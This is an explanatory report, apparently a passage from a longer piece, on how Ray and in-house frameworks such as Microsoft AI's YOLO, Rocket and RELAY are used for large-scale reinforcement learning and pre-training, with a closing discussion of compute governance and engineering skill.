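Meta built torchforge, an RL library, on top of Monarch. PyTorch's *Introducing torchforge* (2025) criticizes existing RL frameworks more directly, saying they often make researchers manage data movement and complicated control flow themselves. According to SourcePulse's *torchforge by meta-pytorch*, torchforge was experimental and its development has since paused, with the work moving into Meta's training library torchtitan. Monarch has continued to gain features, including support for Kubernetes and AMD's GPUs.

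Apple's RLAX has its own central controller, which schedules the learner, the inference servers and the graders. The learner puts new weights on a set of parameter servers, and the inference servers fetch them. The main requirement was that more urgent jobs could take over the TPUs at any moment, so Zhou and colleagues let only the controller initiate work. The controller regularly saves its state, including the position in the training data and the state of the random number generators, so that a restarted run continues with exactly the prompts it would have used without the interruption.

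In their main test, on 1,024 TPUs, they improved an open model's results on competitive programming in under 13 hours. They criticize verl, AReaL, slime and SkyRL, all of which can run on Ray, for repetitive or hard-to-read code in the RL algorithms, not for orchestration.

Anyscale's course promotion lists Apple and xAI as Ray users, so RLAX doesn't prove that Apple avoids Ray. The promotion doesn't say what either company uses Ray for. Google's public RL library, Tunix, coordinates its work with Python threads and JAX, but this doesn't show how Google DeepMind trains Gemini.

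### Who controls Ray

Ray joined the PyTorch Foundation in October 2025, as InfoQ (2025) reported, and Meta launched Monarch around the same time. The foundation already hosted vLLM, the inference software that many RL libraries run alongside Ray. In November 2026, Ray's developers announced a special interest group to work on support for different AI chips.

Shared governance should make it harder for Anyscale alone to change the terms on which others use Ray. This matters because Ray is hard to remove once a library depends on it. When Meta and ByteDance adapted verl to run on Monarch, it produced numerically identical results and ran no slower. But according to PyTorch's *Monarch*, calls to Ray appeared throughout verl's code, well beyond the part meant to contain them, as is common in other frameworks built on Ray.

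Ray's users still need Anyscale's engineers, even with the foundation in place. NVIDIA relied on them to repair the GCS, and OpenAI had similarly valued not having to maintain Ray itself.

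## Microsoft AI's account of its training system, 2026

Cursor and NVIDIA described using Ray for RL. Microsoft AI, the Microsoft division that develops the company's own models, uses Ray for pre-training as well. *MAI-Thinking-1*, its technical report on a reasoning model released in June 2026, shows how Ray fits into a system that Microsoft otherwise largely designed itself. The model has about a trillion parameters and uses 35 billion of them for each token.

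Microsoft has a commercial interest in Ray. Microsoft's *Powering Distributed AI/ML at Scale with Azure and Anyscale* (2025) announced a partnership with Anyscale to bring Ray to the Azure cloud in a new form. But the technical report presents Ray as one component among many and does not promote it.

### Where Ray sits

A training job at Microsoft AI passes through several layers of software before it starts. Kubernetes keeps track of the machines. Kueue, an add-on that manages job queues, determines whether a job has the priority and quota to start, and tries to place it on machines that are close together. Microsoft's own controllers provide Kueue with data on which racks are healthy and which ones each team has reserved. Without reservations, small jobs would scatter across the racks and leave no whole racks free for a large one.

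Once Kueue admits the job, Ray runs the processes inside it. Microsoft's driver programs use rack information from the layers below to place each actor and set which GPUs will communicate as a group. NVIDIA's engineers had to add that information to their Ray cluster themselves.

The training happens in YOLO ("You Only Launch Once"), a framework built on PyTorch. YOLO defines the model, splits it among the GPUs, computes the updates and saves checkpoints. Microsoft wrote it from scratch to have full control over these steps.

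### Recovering from hardware failure

Pre-training ran on about 8,000 NVIDIA GB200 GPUs at one site, and hardware failures are routine at that scale. Because the GPUs exchange data as a group, every actor must be restarted when one machine fails, as Lu notes in *Scaling Ray for AI workloads to 10k node clusters* (2026), an article on Anyscale's blog.

Microsoft prepared for this by using only 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack and keeping the rest as spare capacity. Recovery works as follows:

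1. During training, each process regularly copies its share of the model's state from the GPU to ordinary memory. A separate process writes the copy to storage while training continues, which makes frequent checkpoints affordable.
2. When a machine fails, Ray restarts the actors within the same job. Hot standbys, which are processes already running and ready to take over, fill the gaps. Kubernetes doesn't have to create new containers, which would take longer.
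3. The actors load the latest checkpoint. If many of them need the same data, the system reads it from storage once and broadcasts it over NCCL, because thousands of simultaneous reads could overload a storage server.
4. YOLO repeats the training steps since that checkpoint, and Microsoft compares the loss with the values from before the failure. Two identical YOLO runs on the same hardware give identical results down to the last bit, so a mismatch would reveal a fault.

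Microsoft AI reports 90% goodput for the run, meaning its ideal duration was 90% of its actual duration. The overhead was 51 hours, which implies the run lasted about 510 hours, or three weeks.

| Cause of overhead | Hours | Share of overhead |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs training more slowly than expected | 18 | 35% |
| No training steps running | 14 | 27% |
| Repeating steps after a failure | 6.5 | 13% |
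| Everything else | 12.5 | 25% |

The technical report gives the share for repeated steps as 15%, but 6.5 hours is 13% of 51.

The 90% goodput is relative to the speed the system could achieve in practice, so it does not measure how fast the GPUs ran when nothing was wrong. The final configuration sustained about 20% of their rated 16-bit speed. Microsoft gave up some speed to make its results exactly repeatable.

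Ray's contribution is hard to isolate. Fast restarts mainly reduce the time when no training steps run, which totaled 14 hours, or less than 3% of the run. That time might have been much longer without hot standbys, but Microsoft gives no figure for a comparable run without them. The largest loss came from checkpointing, network and memory problems, and deteriorating hardware, which slowed the GPUs without stopping the job.

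### Rocket, the reinforcement learning framework

Microsoft built a framework called Rocket for reinforcement learning. It uses YOLO as the learner and the open-source software SGLang for inference. Rocket's controller, problem workers and rollout workers are all Ray actors.

The controller sends each task to a problem worker, which first requests 16 attempts from the rollout workers. If between 5% and 80% of them succeed, it requests another 128. Otherwise it drops the task, because attempts that nearly all fail or nearly all succeed contribute little to training. An impossible task therefore uses 16 attempts instead of 144.

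Each rollout worker handles one attempt at a time and passes messages between an SGLang server and the model's tools. The problem worker collects the scores, compares the attempts and sends everything back to the controller, which passes batches to the learner.

Most of the hardware goes to inference. Microsoft's largest RL job used 4,864 GB300 chips, of which 4,096 ran inference and 768 ran the learner. With so many inference servers, some are always crashing, hanging or slowing down. If a server fails during a request, the rollout worker sends the request to another server. If a rollout worker fails, the problem worker requests the rollout again.

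Each server also tests itself and restarts if it is unhealthy, and a router stops sending it work in the meantime. A monitor counts the live actors of each type and restarts the whole job if too few remain. NVIDIA was still working on restarting individual inference servers when it described Nemotron 3 Ultra.

Rocket is asynchronous, so it limits how old a rollout can be. The learner sends new weights to the inference servers after every five gradient steps, and Rocket discards any rollout generated with weights more than eight updates (40 gradient steps) old. Longer rollouts tend to be older when they finish, and they usually come from the hardest problems. Microsoft therefore reduced the size of each training step by a tenth when it allowed longer rollouts.

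Microsoft AI says it built Rocket because no available open-source framework could run asynchronous RL across several thousand GPUs. It cites TRL, OpenRLHF and verl. The last two run on Ray, and Microsoft still used Ray for Rocket. The comparison does not mention NeMo-RL, which NVIDIA has since run on more than 3,000 GPUs, and Microsoft does not say when it made the assessment.

### Where Ray slows down

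At Ray Summit in August 2026, Microsoft's engineers described a bottleneck in Ray Client, according to Philip Wang's recap. Ray Client is the part of Ray that lets a Python program outside a cluster control the cluster. The program connects to a server on the cluster's head node, which makes calls and keeps track of objects and actors for the program. With tens of thousands of workers, all this traffic passes through that one server.

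Microsoft's solution was RELAY, a proxy that batches control messages. The table shows how long it took to create the actors, and how long the slowest 1% of control calls took once the job was running.

| | 8,000 workers | 32,000 workers | 32,000 workers with RELAY | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating actors | 42.6 s | 89.4 s | 32.7 to 34.5 s | 2.6 to 2.7 times |
| Slowest 1% of calls | 18.3 s | 55.3 s | about 3.6 s | about 15 times |

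The recap lists speed-ups of 2.85 and 16.4 times, slightly higher than its own timings imply. Faster control calls probably matter more than faster actor creation, because a job creates actors only when it starts or restarts but makes control calls throughout.

RELAY also arranges its relays in a tree. The driver sends an instruction to a few relays, which pass it on, so it doesn't have to send 32,000 copies itself to reach 32,000 workers. If each relay serves 32 others, three levels are enough to reach 32,768 workers. Ray's creators used a similar method in 2018, when a tree of actors combined results on their way back to the main program.

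Ray's documentation warns that Ray Client may not work as expected for machine learning and recommends submitting such jobs another way. The speed-ups are therefore relative to a method that Ray's developers advise against. A driver inside the cluster might have gained less from RELAY. The 32,000 workers also far outnumber the GPUs in any run that the MAI-Thinking-1 report describes, so the figures may come from a test rather than a real training run.

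Some of Ray's limits apply even without Ray Client. According to Lu, each new actor requires at least four messages between the GCS and the process that owns it, so 40,000 actors require at least 160,000 messages. In the previous year's version of Ray, the GCS's main thread was 61% busy on a cluster of 10,000 machines running no jobs. Anyscale has since reduced the main thread's load to 38% by moving some of its work to other threads.

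Another problem came from Ray's original design, in which every machine can schedule work and so needs a record of the free resources on all the others. Ray sends each change to the GCS and then to every machine, and this could take about 200 seconds on 10,000 machines. As a precaution against errors, the GCS also reset its record every three seconds to the last reports it had received. At startup those reports still showed an empty cluster, so the GCS kept assigning work to machines that were already full.

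Removing that reset was one of the main changes that let Ray reserve machines 303 times faster at this scale. Ray can now run 40,000 actors on 10,000 machines, which it could not do a year earlier. These results come from Anyscale's own tests of a development version of Ray.

In 2018, it made sense for every machine to schedule tasks, because Ray had to place more than a million very short ones a second. A large training run instead creates thousands of long-lived actors, and scheduling them requires accurate information about the whole cluster. Anyscale is now working to concentrate scheduling on a few machines.

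### What Microsoft copied, built and bought

Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) names "self-sufficiency across the entire stack" as one of three guiding principles, but Microsoft relied on other people's work in many places.

| Origin | Components |
|---|---|
| Open source | Kubernetes, Kueue, Ray, PyTorch, SGLang, FlashAttention-4 |
| In-house | YOLO, Rocket, RELAY, rack controllers, hardware tests |
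| Bought | GPUs, networking equipment, electricity, some training data, human ratings |

The first two rows overlap. Microsoft started with PyTorch's checkpointing library but rewrote so much of it that only the public interface and some core logic remain. Saving a checkpoint became more than ten times faster.

Open-source software sometimes became faster than Microsoft's own. FlashAttention is open-source code for attention, the operation that lets a model relate each token to earlier ones. Version 2 ran poorly on GB200 chips when results had to be exactly repeatable, and version 4 was not yet available. Microsoft wrote a replacement that made training steps 1.06 times faster. It later switched to version 4, which was 1.14 times faster than the replacement.

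### Copyable software and scarce chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that chips are the easiest input to AI for governments to control. Officials can count chips, and two developers can't use the same chip capacity at once. A few companies dominate the supply. TSMC makes most of the advanced chips, with machines that only ASML produces. By contrast, anyone can copy published software at almost no cost. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

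Governments would struggle to withhold software like Ray. ByteDance, Alibaba and Z.ai have all built RL libraries on it. Lu thanks a ByteDance engineer, among others, for helping with the work on 10,000-machine clusters. Once such improvements are in Ray's public code, American and Chinese developers can use them equally.

YOLO and Rocket are harder to copy. Microsoft tested models on YOLO's source code because it was confident that no model had trained on it, which suggests the code is still private. But Microsoft's technical report explains many of the design choices, so a capable team could imitate them. Sastry and colleagues expected leading developers to become more secretive about their algorithms, which would make private software a more lasting advantage.

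Later work has cast doubt on whether controlling chips will remain effective. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a model that needs 8,000 GPUs today would need about 300 in three years. At the fastest, it would need two or three in two years. If such progress continues, developers could eventually train dangerous models on hardware too small for anyone to monitor.

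*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that developers can already stay below legal thresholds for training compute by distilling an existing model, or training a new one to imitate it. Fine-tuning an existing model typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for pre-training. Both approaches require a strong model that someone else has already trained, so they weaken control over the spread of capabilities more than control over who reaches the frontier.

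In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) argues that a shift towards inference could undermine rules based on training compute, particularly if the inference happens after a model's release. He finds the effects less clear when inference happens during training, as it does in Rocket. Microsoft's largest RL job still needed 4,864 chips, but inference servers do not have to be near the learner, and Cursor's inference servers run on clusters in the United States and Europe. Monitoring might therefore have to connect several smaller sites to a single run. Developers are also finding ways to spread the learner's work across sites, though according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), it is unclear how well these methods can keep up with the largest data centers.

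### Whether engineering skill is scarcer

Anyone can download Ray, but Microsoft still needed engineers who could diagnose its bottleneck and build RELAY. If few teams can do this, the shortage of skilled engineers might limit AI development more than the supply of chips does.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. It found that training compute accounted for 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. Among smaller models, some developers needed up to 61 times less compute than others for the same score. Microsoft had the highest estimated compute efficiency of the large developers, at 60.5 times that of small ones, but all the models in the study predate MAI-Thinking-1.

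This favors chips over skill less than it seems to, because Mertens and colleagues estimated compute from the size of each model and the amount of text it trained on, not from how many chips a developer owned or how long it used them. A team that keeps its GPUs busier and recovers faster from failures can train a larger model on the same hardware. Mertens and colleagues attribute that improvement to compute, so their study cannot show how much good infrastructure helps.

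Microsoft reports that an earlier version of the model ran at 18% of the rated speed of 4,096 GPUs, and that the company's engineers raised this to 22%. That increased output by about a fifth, as much as adding roughly 900 GPUs. The gain is valuable, but compute at the frontier grew by a factor of about 5,000 in the data that Mertens and colleagues used, so better engineering of this kind could not make up for a large shortage of chips.

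Skill could still be essential if chips are of little use without it. Economists call two inputs complements if having more of one makes the other more valuable, and substitutes if one can replace the other. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that whether an input becomes a bottleneck depends on how strongly it complements the other inputs.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, research compute and skilled labor are substitutes. When they accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, they found that the two were complements. Their data covers research labor in general, so it doesn't measure how scarce infrastructure engineers are. Microsoft's experience doesn't settle the question either,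 because the company had both plenty of chips and the engineers to use them.
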